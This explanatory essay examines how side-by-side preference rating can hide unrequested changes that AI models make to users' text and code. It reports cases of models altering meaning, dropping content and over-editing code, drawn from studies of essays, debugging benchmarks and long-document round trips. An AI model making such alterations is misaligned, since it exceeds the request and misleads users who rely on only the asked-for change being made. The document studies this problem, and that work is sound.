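# Why side-by-side comparison of AI responses hides unrequested changes to a user's text or code

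## What does a rater see when comparing two edited versions?

Side-by-side comparison is a common way to collect human judgments about AI systems. A person (the rater) reads two responses to the same request and says which is better. Companies use these judgments to evaluate and train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

Side-by-side comparison suits requests that don't involve existing text, such as a question about history or a request for a limerick, because nearly everything that matters is in the response. But people often give a model their own email, report or program and ask for one limited change. The quality of the result then depends partly on what the model left alone, which the edited version by itself doesn't show. A model can strengthen a claim, drop a sentence or replace the author's phrasing, and the result may still read well, perhaps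 better than before.

### How a choice becomes training data

A user supplies a request and an *original*, the text or code before the model changes it. One model answers the request twice, or two models answer it once each. The rater reads the two outputs and picks one. The company then stores the prompt, which contains the request and the original, along with the output the rater chose and the one the rater rejected.

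Engineers use a large collection of such records to train a *reward model*, a separate model that takes in a prompt and an output and scores the output. Training adjusts it until the outputs that raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. In another round of training, the language model produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

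The reward model receives the user's original because it is in the prompt, but the record doesn't include the rater's reason for preferring one output. A rater who liked an output's rhythm and never noticed a missing sentence leaves the same record as one who noticed the cut and approved of it.

In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) say that the most common kind of feedback in RLHF is a choice between two outputs. They point out that the two may differ in many ways at once and may both be bad, yet the rater usually has to pick one. They propose having someone edit a single response and pairing the edited version with the original, so that the two differ only where the editor made changes. Eighteen professional writers made 8,035 such edits to 1,057 AI-written paragraphs of fiction and creative nonfiction. The study does not measure damage to a user's text, because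 the paragraphs were the models' own prose and no user had asked anyone to preserve them. But the criticism of pairs that differ in many ways at once also applies when raters compare two edited versions of a user's text.

### An example: the pump note

Suppose an engineer drafts this note to a colleague:

> We has tested the new valve on 12 pumps, and it probably reduces leaks. Two pumps failed in the second week. Please dont order more untill Dana confirms the supplier.

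The engineer pastes it into a chatbot with the request "Fix the spelling and grammar." The note contains three errors: "has" should be "have", "dont" needs an apostrophe, and "untill" has one *l* too many. Two outputs come back, and a rater sees them like this:

| Output A | Output B |
|---|---|
| We have tested the new valve on 12 pumps, and it probably reduces leaks. Two pumps failed in the second week. Please don't order more until Dana confirms the supplier. | We tested the new valve on 12 pumps and found that it reduces leaks. Please hold further orders until Dana confirms the supplier. |

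Both versions are grammatical, and neither has a visible gap. B is shorter, at 23 words against 30, and sounds more professional. A careful rater may notice that A mentions two failed pumps and B does not, but can't tell from the two versions alone whether the sentence was cut from B or added to A. To find out, the rater has to go back to the original and compare all three texts.

A *diff* does that work for the reader. It is a display of what an output inserted, deleted or replaced, compared with the original, and programmers use diffs routinely when they review one another's code. Here is B as a diff, with deletions struck through and insertions in bold:

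> We ~~has~~ tested the new valve on 12 pumps~~,~~ and **found that** it ~~probably~~ reduces leaks. ~~Two pumps failed in the second week.~~ Please ~~dont order more untill~~ **hold further orders until** Dana confirms the supplier.

The engineer thought the valve probably worked and reported two failures. B removes both the doubt and the failures, which would give a manager reason to decide differently about fitting the valve to another hundred pumps. The same display for A would show only three one-word corrections. A rating screen that shows each output's changes in this way is called a *diff-aware interface*.

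Now take a third output, C:

> We have tested the new valve on 12 pumps, and it reduces leaks. Please don't order more until Dana confirms the supplier.

Every word in C either comes from the engineer or corrects one of the three errors, so C looks even more like a faithful proofread than B does. But C has lost "probably" and the sentence on failures. B has the same losses, which makes each of them a *shared alteration* when the rater compares B and C, and the rater can't discover them by comparing the two outputs. Even a rater who finds the losses by checking the original can only choose between two texts that have them, and if the interface requires a choice, one of those texts will enter the training data as the good example.

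### Sorting the changes

An *unrequested alteration* is a change to the original that the request neither asked for nor made necessary. It comes in three main kinds. After a *meaning change*, the text claims something different, or the code does something different. *Dropped content* is material from the original that is missing from the output although nobody asked for it to go. A *stylistic rewrite* brings in new wording, tone or structure where the request did not call for any. B contains all three, mixed in with legitimate corrections:

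| Change in B | Status under "Fix the spelling and grammar" |
|---|---|
| "has tested" becomes "tested" | Covered by the request, though "have tested" stays closer to the engineer's tense |
| "untill" becomes "until" | Covered by the request |
| "probably" goes, "found that" comes in | Meaning change |
| The sentence on the two failures goes | Dropped content |
| "dont order more" becomes "hold further orders" | Stylistic rewrite, which removes a spelling error along the way |

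These kinds of change overlap. Deleting "probably" also removes material, but it matters because it makes the claim stronger. The missing apostrophe in "dont" was a reason for the model to correct the phrase, but not to replace it. Even "hold further orders" could mislead, since a purchasing clerk could read it as an instruction to pause orders the company has already placed.

*Fidelity* is how well an output keeps what the request didn't ask to change. It is easy to confuse with similarity, but a small edit can leave the text very similar and still reduce fidelity. Deleting "Probably" and the space after it removes only 9 of the 166 characters in the engineer's note, but it also removes the engineer's uncertainty. Replacing "dont order more" with "hold further orders" changes more characters and does less harm.

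Researchers who build text-editing systems have run into the same difficulty. In *Improving Iterative Text Revision by Learning Where to Edit*, Kim, Du and colleagues (2022) used a collection of human revisions that separates edits that change meaning from edits that do not, and sorts the second group by purpose (fluency, coherence, clarity, style or other). They found that many edits in the collection had in fact changed the meaning, often because people revising whole documents had reorganized paragraphs and added new content. They filtered out such cases by comparing the length and character-level similarity of the old and new versions, and discarded nearly 40% of the data. A filter of that sort catches wholesale additions and deletions, but it would likely miss a small change in meaning, such as the removal of the word "probably".

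Grammar corrections can shift meaning too. Kim and colleagues give an example of a fluency edit that changes technology requiring "knowledge about the research" to technology requiring knowledge "to conduct the research". The edit changes the meaning, since someone can know about research without being able to carry it out. It came from a collection of student essays that professional English instructors had marked by hand, so even skilled people acting in good faith will sometimes disagree about where correction ends. The pump note is a clearer case, because no rule of English grammar required deleting the two failed pumps.

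### What a request permits

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, covers this under the heading "Avoid overstepping". When a user or developer asks a model to transform a text, the model should change only what they asked it to change. OpenAI's examples of transformations are translating, adding annotations and changing the formatting, and proofreading is clearly similar.

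The rule comes with a code example in which a necessary change and an unrequested one affect the same line. A developer supplies a short Python function that is supposed to return the smallest number in a list, and asks for type annotations, which are labels that state what kind of value each variable holds. The function wrongly starts its running minimum at 0, so it returns 0 for a list containing 3 and 5. In the answer that OpenAI approves, the model adds the labels and changes 0 to 0.0 because the label for that variable calls for a decimal number, but it leaves the bug in place. In the answer that OpenAI classes as a violation, the model fixes the bug by starting the running minimum at infinity.

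The request made it necessary to change 0 to 0.0. Changing it to infinity was not requested, and it changes the code's meaning because the function now returns different results. It is also an improvement. Given the list of 3 and 5, the version with 0.0 returns 0.0 and the version with infinity returns 3.0, so a rater who ran both would have a good reason to prefer the second. A rater who rewards an unrequested change like this is not necessarily being careless.

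The argument for leaving the bug alone is that the developer should decide whether to fix it. The developer had asked for only the modified code, so a fix would have arrived without explanation, and other parts of the program may have relied on the old behavior. In an ordinary chat, OpenAI's preferred answer contains the same unrepaired code plus a note that describes the likely bug and suggests a fix. The same approach to the pump note would be to return output A, perhaps with a remark that the second sentence could be clearer about why the pumps failed.

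The rule is a default that OpenAI lets users and developers override only explicitly, whereas hints from context can override weaker guidelines. The verb in the request therefore matters a good deal. "Proofread" and "fix the spelling and grammar" permit corrections. "Improve" also permits better phrasing, so "hold further orders" would be acceptable. "Rewrite" permits new wording and structure throughout. None of these requests gives the model a reason to change "probably reduces" to "reduces" or to remove the failures, so those changes are unrequested whichever verb the engineer uses. "Cut this to one sentence" makes some loss necessary, and the dispute is then about which facts the model should have kept. This reading of the verbs applies OpenAI's general rule to everyday requests, and reasonable people could draw the line for "improve" somewhat differently.

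The training data for dedicated editing models shows a similar gradient. In *COEDIT*, Raheja, Kumar and colleagues (2023) trained a model on about 82,000 examples, each of which pairs an instruction and a source text with an edited version. In their example for "Fix the grammar", three verbs change tense and no other word changes. In their example for "Rewrite to make this easier to understand", a sentence about what *forecasters* consider a hurricane's most treacherous aspect becomes one about what "is considered" its most dangerous aspect, with no mention of forecasters. In an example that asks for a more neutral tone, "exposé" becomes "statements". The team deliberately allowed style edits to change the meaning somewhat, provided that the result stayed close to the source and did not add information or update facts. That condition guards against additions more clearly than against omissions,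 so an example of good editing could still leave out the forecasters.

At the strict end of this range, a correct proofread leaves most of the text unchanged. Output A keeps 27 of the engineer's 30 words. Raheja and colleagues measured this by scoring a baseline that returned every sentence as it was, errors included. On a standard grammar test, the baseline scored 40.5 for overlap with human corrections, and their mid-sized model scored 60.7.

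Some requests are ambiguous whatever verb the user chooses. OpenAI lets a model take actions that are logically necessary to fulfill a request, as long as it tells the user, but says it should ask before taking actions that go beyond what the request clearly implies. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants some code rewritten "to be more efficient", and in the approved response, the model asks whether the user means time or space. Given "clean this up", a model could similarly return a proofread version and offer to go further.

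The October 27, 2025 version of the *Model Spec* contains the editing rule in this form, but the idea is older. When OpenAI introduced the document in 2024, its default behaviors already included being as helpful as possible "without overstepping". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record two later revisions, in December 2025 and August 2026, and neither summary mentions a change to the editing rule.

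A published rule shows how a developer intends a model to behave, but the model may not fully follow it yet. OpenAI trains its models toward the document's principles but concedes that the models in its products do not yet fully reflect them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behavior that Anthropic intends for its model Claude, and states that the text plays a crucial role in training. A developer can therefore train a model on a rule against overstepping and also on the choices of raters who liked an output that overstepped. If the raters could not see the overstepping, the developer may not know that their choices conflict with the rule.

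### Where the original appears on the screen

A rating screen can leave out the original text or code, include it in the prompt, show it in its own column, or mark each output's changes against it. The best-known screens mostly include it in the prompt.

InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that led to ChatGPT, is the classic example. Its raters read a prompt and an output together, scored the output's overall quality from 1 to 7, and answered questions about it, including whether it had followed the instruction. They then ranked all the outputs for that prompt from best to worst. If the prompt was an editing request, it included the original, but raters had to find the changes themselves in each of the four to nine outputs.

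On Chatbot Arena, a public site that academic researchers launched in 2023, a visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer in adjacent columns, and the visitor votes. If the visitor pastes in a draft, it appears in their own message above the two answers. These voters have an advantage over paid raters because they may have written the draft and remember what was in it, but they don't have to reread it before voting.

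Copilot Arena, a research extension for VS Code, shows two suggested completions, one above the other, where the programmer is typing, and the programmer accepts one. The programmer sees their own code in place, which is better than having it buried in a prompt. But a completion mainly adds new code, so it has little existing code to damage. A vote between two completions is therefore weak evidence of how programmers would judge two revisions of a function they had already written.

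The closest match to the pump note is the human evaluation that Raheja and colleagues ran on their editing model. Three linguistic experts judged each of 50 inputs. They saw the instruction, the source text and two edited versions, one from the team's model and one from GPT3-Edit, a much larger OpenAI model built for editing. They did not know which model had produced which version. The team asked them to consider fluency, accuracy and whether the edit preserved the meaning, and then to pick the better output or answer "tie" or "neither". In describing the task, the team does not mention a diff. The experts preferred the team's model on 64% of inputs and GPT3-Edit on 10%, called 4% a tie, and rejected both outputs on 22%.

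These conditions were favorable. The raters were specialists who had been reminded to check the meaning. They could also choose "neither" to reject a pair like B and C, and they chose it for more than a fifth of the inputs. The model was built mainly to edit single sentences, and comparing three versions of a sentence takes seconds. Comparing three versions of a ten-page report could take most of an hour. Yet each expert still combined fluency, accuracy and meaning into one overall verdict, so the 64% doesn't measure how often experts preferred a smoother edit to a more faithful one.

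All four screens let the rater consult the original, but none is known to mark how an output differs from it. This is weak evidence that diffs are rare in preference collection, because four cases are a small sample and Chatbot Arena and InstructGPT served requests of every kind, not only editing. The InstructGPT screen is also four years old, so it doesn't show what OpenAI's paid raters see today. Exceptions are most likely in coding, because programmers already expect to review changes as diffs. A company that collects preferences on code edits may well show diffs on an internal screen that outsiders never see.

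## How often do models change what they were not asked to change?

A rating screen without a diff would do little harm if models rarely made unrequested changes. Researchers have measured how much models change in student essays, short Python functions, and work documents such as ledgers and recipes. The evidence is strongest for code, because a researcher can break a working program in one place and know the smallest correct fix. An essay has no single correct revision, so studies of prose rely on less direct measures.

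### Essays

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) compared students' revisions of their own essays with revisions by three models. The essays, written before ChatGPT existed, came from a public collection in which 86 university students each wrote an opinion piece on self-driving cars, received comments from a human expert and then revised their draft. The team gave the same first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku to revise.

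The study used five kinds of instruction: general revision, "minimal" edits, grammar, completing the essay from its first paragraph, and expanding it. The grammar instruction, "revise this essay for grammar", permits the least change, so it is the best test for unrequested alterations. The "minimal" instruction was looser than its name suggests. It told the model to "rewrite this essay" at a similar word count, so a model that replaced the wording throughout was following the instruction.

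One student wrote that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars and that "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the student's reason. It also deleted "perhaps", much as output B dropped "probably" from the pump note, and added that America is not ready "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages". These changes turn the student's doubts about the technology into a case for introducing it later. The edited paragraph is also incoherent, since it gives a favorable balance of benefits as the reason for waiting. But it is grammatical, and a rater who saw only the edited version could easily blame the student for the faulty reasoning.

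The team ran the instructions both with and without the expert's comments. The comments addressed claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so a model given them received requests for new content along with the instruction to fix the grammar. Some of Claude Haiku's additions, such as a remark about production costs, may be responses to those requests, but the reversed reason is harder to explain that way.

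Abdulhai and colleagues write that the models frequently changed a writer's conclusion, but they support this with examples rather than a count. Their study shows that a grammar edit can reverse a claim, but not how often this happens.

Across all the essays, the researchers measured movement in an *embedding space*. An embedding model turns a text into hundreds of numbers that act as coordinates. Texts with similar content land close together, so the distance between a draft and its revision roughly indicates how much changed. For grammar edits without the expert's comments, the shifts were tiny: 0.010 for Claude, 0.012 for Gemini and 0.013 for GPT-5 mini. With the comments, they rose to 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini, about three times as much. Much of the movement under the grammar instruction probably came from the comments, which had asked for more than grammar.

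The instruction made an even larger difference. Measured with a second embedding model, grammar edits by Gemini and GPT-5 mini moved the essays by 0.039 and 0.051, while their "minimal" rewrites moved them by 0.240 to 0.347. Much of the large shift found for even minimal edits therefore came from the word "rewrite" in the instruction.

These distances are only indirect evidence about meaning. More formal wording can shift a text a long way without changing any of its claims, while deleting "perhaps" may barely shift it. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested this weakness by comparing embeddings with scoring programs written for particular kinds of document. The embeddings tended to rate damaged documents as close to the originals because they still looked alike despite consequential errors. So neither a small shift, such as 0.01, nor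 a large one, such as 0.3, establishes whether a conclusion was reversed.

The direction of the shifts matters more than their size. Students revising their own drafts moved the essays in many directions, but all three models pushed them the same way when making general revisions. In the examples that Abdulhai and colleagues discuss, the text became more favorable to self-driving cars. If different models tend to make the same kind of change, the outputs a rater compares will often share alterations even when they come from different models.

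Word counts show stylistic rewriting more clearly. Students typically changed the frequency of any class of word by less than 5%. Under the general instruction, the models cut pronouns by 40–60% and raised adjectives by 57–90%, which made personal writing impersonal. The "minimal" rewrites show nearly the same pattern. Both instructions allowed new wording, so these figures show how the models write when they are free to reword, not how often they exceed a narrow request.

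In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to a chatbot. Those who let it write much of the essay reported that the essay was less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as the people who wrote alone. They had chosen how heavily to use the chatbot, and nobody had asked it for a limited edit. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that people's satisfaction with a text shows whether it still sounds like them.

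### Code with a known smallest repair

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, avoided judging revisions by eye. They took 400 Python tasks from a public benchmark that supplies a correct solution and a set of tests for each. A program then put one or two small bugs into each solution, for example by changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" or by starting a count one place too late. The team kept a task only if the broken version failed its tests. The functions average about ten lines, and no repair needs to change more than two lines.

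Because the team knew what it had broken, it could measure how much further a model went than necessary. The measure is *excess edit distance*:

> excess edit distance = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

C is the corrupted function, G is the known smallest repair (the "gold" repair) and M is the model's repair. The distance d between two versions is the number of code tokens you must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divided by the number of tokens in the longer version. A token is a unit such as a name, number, keyword or bracket. Comments and formatting don't count.

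Suppose a teacher's program counts how many scores reach the pass mark:

```python
def count_passing(scores, pass_mark):
    return sum(s > pass_mark for s in scores)
```

A student who scores exactly the pass mark should pass, so `>` should be `>=`. The body has 11 tokens and the smallest repair replaces one, which gives a distance of 1/11, or 0.09. Now suppose a model returns this body:

```python
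    if not scores:
        return 0
    return sum(s >= pass_mark for s in scores)
```

The model fixed the bug and also added six tokens to handle an empty list, for which the function already returned 0. That makes seven token edits in a body of 17 tokens, a distance of 0.41, so the excess is 0.41 − 0.09 = 0.32. The excess is high because the function is so short. In a function of 110 tokens, the benchmark average, the same needless check would give an excess of about 0.05, and a model would have to add about 48 tokens to reach 0.30.

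Some models go much further than that. One function in the benchmark had an off-by-one error that could be fixed by changing one line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding code to validate inputs, convert data types, handle missing values and resample a curve. Both the one-line fix and GPT-5.4's version pass all five tests. Zhu and colleagues gave the same function to 20 models, five times each. Among the models that passed every time, the median number of lines inserted per model ranged from 2 to 60.

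The spread is also wide over the full set of tasks. These are results for some of the models with reasoning switched on. The excess is averaged over repairs that passed the tests.

| Model | Passed the tests (plain request) | Excess (plain request) | Excess (asked to keep the original code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 85% | 0.15 | 0.08 |
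| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76% | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72% | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 0.44 | 0.23 |

Claude Opus 4.7 repaired the most functions in this group and changed the least, so a model can fix code without rewriting it. OpenAI's models improved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 but still made large edits. Newer models did not always over-edit less, since Claude Opus 4.6 had a slightly lower excess than Opus 4.7. Neither reasoning nor greater size reliably reduced over-editing.

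Averages don't show how often models make unneeded changes, so Zhu and colleagues expanded the set to 2,000 broken functions and had five models repair each one. Of the 10,000 repairs, 8,195 passed the tests. Among the passing repairs, about 32% changed no more than the smallest repair did, half had an excess above 0.1, and 530 (6%) had an excess of at least 0.5.

If the two repairs in a side-by-side comparison were drawn independently from the passing repairs in this collection, both would have an excess above 0.1 about a quarter of the time. The true share is probably higher, because some bugs lead to over-editing more than others. Of the bug types that Zhu and colleagues single out, errors in list slice boundaries had the largest excess, at 0.35, but also the highest pass rate, at 87%, so an easy bug can evidently lead to a large rewrite.

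### What the extra code does

Excess edit distance measures the size of a change, not its effect. To find out what the 530 largest repairs contained, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 propose categories of over-editing, finalized the definitions, and then had it label each repair. A repair can have several labels.

| Kind of over-editing | Share of the 530 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive generalization | 64.2% | Handling for JSON, strings and lists, where one condition was wrong |
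| Data-flow rewrite | 63.2% | New dictionaries and loops in place of a simple count |
| Contract drift | 34.7% | A different format for the output file |
| Feature accretion | 23.6% | New lines, labels, a legend and a grid on a plot |
| Dependency fallback | 3.2% | A built-in word list in case the usual one is missing |

A data-flow rewrite is the closest code equivalent of a stylistic rewrite, since the program may do the same job in a different way. Contract drift is a change in meaning. In the table's example, the original function recorded processor usage as one record per line, while GPT-5.5's repair wrote all the records as a single array. The repair passed its tests, but any other program that read the file line by line would probably stop working.

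GPT-5.5 later labeled all 8,195 passing repairs in the same way. It found contract drift in 1.6% of those that were no larger than the smallest repair and in 36.4% of the largest. Weighting each size group by its number of repairs gives an overall rate of roughly one in five. This is the closest figure in these studies to a frequency of meaning changes, but it is rough. When Zhu and colleagues had five models label the same sample of repairs, the models' labels agreed least on contract drift. GPT-5.5 had also written 213 of the 530 largest repairs, although excluding those did not change which two categories were most common.

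A large excess isn't always a fault. A bug can have several good repairs, and a competent programmer may not choose the one that reverses the damage. One person therefore checked 100 high-excess repairs without knowing which model had written them, and judged that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid alternatives and 4 were unclear. So 17.7% of the 96 clear cases were legitimate repairs that the measure wrongly scored as excessive, though with a sample of this size the true share could plausibly be between about 11% and 27%. The measure still tracks what people care about fairly well. In a small comparison, it mostly matched developers' judgments of which of two patches was more faithful.

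### The effect of asking

The plain request in Zhu and colleagues' test ended "Fix and complete my function." "Complete" could mean adding things, so some of the extra code may have been partly requested. The second version removed most of that doubt by adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible".

This clause lowered the excess in all 50 combinations of model and setting, and the average fell from 0.195 to 0.131. The share of repairs that passed the tests rose slightly, from 81.5% to 83.7%, so preserving the original did not make the repairs less reliable. The models that had over-edited most improved most, as the table of models shows.

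The clause removed about a third of the excess, and stricter wording may remove more. With Qwen3-14B, a small open model, the general clause cut the excess from 0.123 to 0.074, a request for the smallest possible patch cut it to 0.035, and a limit of three edited lines cut it to 0.024. The pass rate stayed between 79% and 81% throughout. At least for this model, much of the over-editing was default behavior that users could prevent with instructions, though most probably don't know they need to.

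In a second benchmark, *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told every model in the main test to make minimal edits and still found a good deal of unnecessary editing. They measured *precision*, roughly the share of a model's edited lines that the repair needed, allowing for sound repairs that take a line or two more than the reference repair. If a repair needs two lines and a model edits eight, precision is about 25%.

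On 5,751 programs with single-line bugs, GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests 76% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed at almost the same rate, but GPT-5.1-Codex had a precision of only 40%, compared with 72% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Someone who looked only at test results would have ranked the two models as equals. The precision figures are somewhat pessimistic because the team had removed 1,838 easy programs that at least seven of the nine models had repaired perfectly.

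Chai and colleagues also tested later models on 484 harder programs, which had bugs spanning several lines and included some files of more than a thousand lines. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a precision of 78%, and GPT-5.5 reached 61%, even though GPT-5.5 passed more tests than Claude. Zhu and colleagues found the same order. Their result is useful confirmation because they made their bugs with fixed rules, while Chai and colleagues had language models write them.

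When Chai and colleagues dropped the instruction to edit minimally, precision fell below 60% for every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision dropped by 40 percentage points, and GPT-5.1-Codex's was under 20%. Letting models try again, or showing them the test results, helped them fix more bugs but did not make their edits more precise. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached only about 50% precision. Test results can reveal that something is still wrong, but not that a model made a needless change that passes the tests.

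### Long documents and repeated edits

A ledger with hundreds of entries is harder to check by eye than a ten-line function. Laban and colleagues built the DELEGATE-52 benchmark around documents like the ledger. It covers 52 fields, including accounting, music notation, crystallography and cooking, and uses real files of up to about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

Laban and colleagues used edits that a second edit can undo, so they could score the results without writing a correct answer for each edit. In one task, a model splits a nonprofit's ledger into a separate file for each category of expense. In a new session, the model receives those files and an instruction to merge them back into one ledger in date order. The merge should restore the original ledger, so any difference counts as an error. They call each pair of edits a *round trip* and ran ten in a row, with each of the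 20 edits starting from the previous one's output.

Each field has its own program for comparing the restored document with the original. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Reordering the ingredients does not lower the score, but changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers it a lot. This method comes much closer to measuring meaning than an embedding does, although it can detect only the kinds of content that the program was written to parse.

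All 19 models damaged the documents. After one round trip, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.8%, GPT-5.4 94.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 94.2%. After ten, their scores had fallen to 80.9%, 71.5% and 73.1%, an average loss of about 25%, compared with 50% across all 19 models. These losses include both missing content and content that was still there but wrong.

The 25% figure is the damage accumulated over 20 edits that nobody checked. The losses were uneven, so the average loss per edit does not describe a typical edit. Most round trips did little harm, but a few lowered the score by ten points or more, and these accounted for about 80% of the total loss. In the first round trip, a failure this large occurred in 6.5% of Gemini's runs and in about 14% of Claude's and GPT-5.4's. These rates are more relevant than the final scores to someone who asks for a single edit, though each rate covers two edits.

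Even the rates for one round trip include errors other than unrequested alterations. The two instructions together ask for no net change, so any difference at the end is unwanted and counts as damage. If a model converts a ledger to euros and back, the damage might be a wrong amount, which is a failure to do what the user asked, or a missing note that had nothing to do with currency, which is an unrequested alteration. The rates also exclude anything the model changed in the first step and happened to restore in the second.

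The tasks are also harder than proofreading. To split, merge or classify material, a model must handle every part of a document, and Laban and colleagues found that such restructuring caused more errors than local changes. The results therefore probably overstate the risk of asking for a small correction to a short text. The risk grows with the length of the text. GPT-5.4 scored 97.3% after one round trip with documents of 1,000 tokens and 90.1% with documents of 10,000. After ten round trips, the scores were 91.4% and 59.9%.

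Python was the only field in which most models did well, with 17 of the 19 bringing the code back without loss. The debugging tests, which led to large rewrites, involved a different task. In a round trip, the model receives working code and exact instructions for transforming it. In a debugging test, it is asked to fix code that contains a bug, and Zhu and colleagues suspect that a small bug leads models to treat the surrounding code as possibly faulty too. A request to fix code may therefore invite more unrequested changes than a request to convert it.

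Laban and colleagues gave four OpenAI models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, and the models' final scores were an average of six points lower than without the tools. A model that can search and replace doesn't have to retype a whole document, but the setup was basic and the models still retyped many of the files. GPT-5.4, which used code more than the others, lost only three points, so tools might raise scores in a better system.

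None of these benchmarks covers the newest models, which may well do better. The final score of OpenAI's models on DELEGATE-52 rose from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, released 16 months later. Weaker models lost points mainly by deleting content, while the strongest ones mostly kept the right number of items but got some of them wrong. Counting the entries in a ledger would reveal a missing payment, but finding a wrong amount requires checking each entry against the original.

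## Why do raters miss unrequested alterations?

Raters have to find unrequested alterations on their own, which takes much more work than choosing the version that reads better. If they already knew that a model had reversed a student's claim or changed the format of a log file, they would see the alteration at once.

### Three texts instead of two

A rater can choose the smoother of outputs B and C by reading two short notes, 45 words in all. To check their fidelity, the rater must also read the engineer's original and compare each sentence with its counterparts in B and C. For each difference in wording, the rater decides whether "Fix the spelling and grammar" called for the change and, if it didn't, how much harm the change does. The rater must then weigh the harm in B against the harm in C, and both against any difference in style.

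Raters can also miss changes by checking in only one direction. A rater who checks each sentence in B against the original will find the new wording but may miss the two failed pumps, because no sentence in B mentions them. To find dropped content, the rater has to start from the original and look for each of its sentences in the output. A thorough rater therefore checks every output in both directions.

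A rater who checks each sentence of the engineer's three-sentence note against two outputs makes six comparisons. A 200-sentence report would take 400, plus extra searching wherever a model had merged or reordered paragraphs. The same rater could form an opinion of the style from the first page, and could answer "Which is better?" without doing the check.

Psychologists have studied several parts of the rater's task, but participants in the experiments below looked at pictures, read single sentences or put prices on used books. None of them rated AI edits, so applying the results to raters is an inference, and it is safer for some results than for others.

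### The other output becomes the standard

People judge most things against a reference point, which can change with what they see. Christopher Hsee of the University of Chicago has studied how this works when people see two options together. *Weighing the Options*, an article from Chicago Booth, the university's business school, uses house hunting as an example. A buyer who looks at one house may compare it with a friend's house or an average one. A buyer who looks at two is more likely to compare them with each other and think less about houses in general.

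Raters should judge an edit against the original, but side-by-side comparison has them judge it against another output. Given B and C, a rater sees that one note says "hold further orders" where the other says "don't order more", and that B's opening is a little brisker. Those differences are mostly a matter of taste. Neither note mentions the failed pumps, so comparing the two doesn't reveal that omission.

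A long-standing idea in the psychology of choice is that people disregard what two options have in common and choose based on the differences. This makes sense when choosing a house, since a garage that both houses have is no reason to prefer either. It also makes sense when a rater compares B and C, because a loss they share can't make one better than the other. A rater who disregards the loss is doing the task properly, but the task provides no way to report it.

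Comparing two outputs can still give the rater a rough warning of an alteration that only one of them contains. For example, if B drops the failures and A keeps them, the difference can prompt the rater to check the original.

Even a rater who goes back to the original can miss a change. Psychologists use the term *change blindness* for people's difficulty in noticing a change that happens while something interrupts their view. *The hazards of perception*, an article about a demonstration for learner drivers, describes the usual method. The viewer repeatedly sees a picture of a road, a blank screen, the same picture with a car or pedestrian removed, and another blank screen. A blink or an eye movement can also be enough of an interruption. In an experiment by Simons and Levin, a researcher began a conversation with a pedestrian. While workmen carried a door between the two, a different person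 took the researcher's place. Only half of the pedestrians noticed the switch.

A rater who compares an original with an output also has to look away from one to see the other, and has to scroll if the document is long. The rater never sees the change happen, so they have to remember one version while reading the other. But we can't infer much about raters from the pedestrians' failure rate of one half, because the pedestrians had no reason to expect a change and no chance to look again, whereas a rater can look back as often as necessary.

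Checking a response against the user's original is similar to rereading a passage. When people read a short passage twice, they miss a fair number of substitutions by words of similar meaning, even when they know that a word may have changed. They miss more when nothing in the passage has drawn their attention to the word. If a user asks for spelling and grammar corrections, the rater's attention goes to errors such as "dont" and "untill", which makes a change to a word like "probably" easier to miss.

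### Missing words leave nothing to see

A rater can read a sentence the model added and wonder where it came from, but a deleted sentence isn't there to read. Output C reads as a complete note without the sentence the model deleted.

Readers miss omissions even when the omission leaves an error behind. In *Failure to detect function word repetitions and omissions in reading*, Staub, Dodge and Cohen (2019) tracked the eye movements of 51 students as they read short sentences. Of these sentences, 36 had one correct version and three faulty ones. After reading one of the 36 and clearing it from the screen, students were asked, "Was there anything wrong with that sentence?" Another 72 sentences, all correct, came with ordinary comprehension questions so that the students would read for meaning.

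| Version | Example | Share of trials on which readers reported an error |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Amanda jumped off the swing and landed on her feet. | 3.1% |
| Repeated noun | Amanda jumped off the swing swing and landed on her feet. | 90.2% |
| Missing "the" | Amanda jumped off swing and landed on her feet. | 67.5% |
| Repeated "the" | Amanda jumped off the the swing and landed on her feet. | 45.8% |

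The readers failed to notice about a third of the missing words. Looking at the words on both sides of the gap helped only slightly: they caught the error 71% of the time, compared with 64% when they had looked at only one. Students who did better on the comprehension questions were not reliably better at noticing a missing "the", and neither were slower readers, though with only 51 students, a modest advantage could have gone undetected.

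Staub and colleagues suggest that readers make rapid, unconscious guesses about what a text contains. The eyes often skip "the" or land on it by accident, so the reading system may treat an apparent error with that word as a slip of the eyes, and the sentence seems normal to the reader. In *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions?*, Huang and Staub (2021) reviewed several experiments from their laboratory and found that when readers failed to notice an error, their eye movements generally showed no sign that they had registered it.

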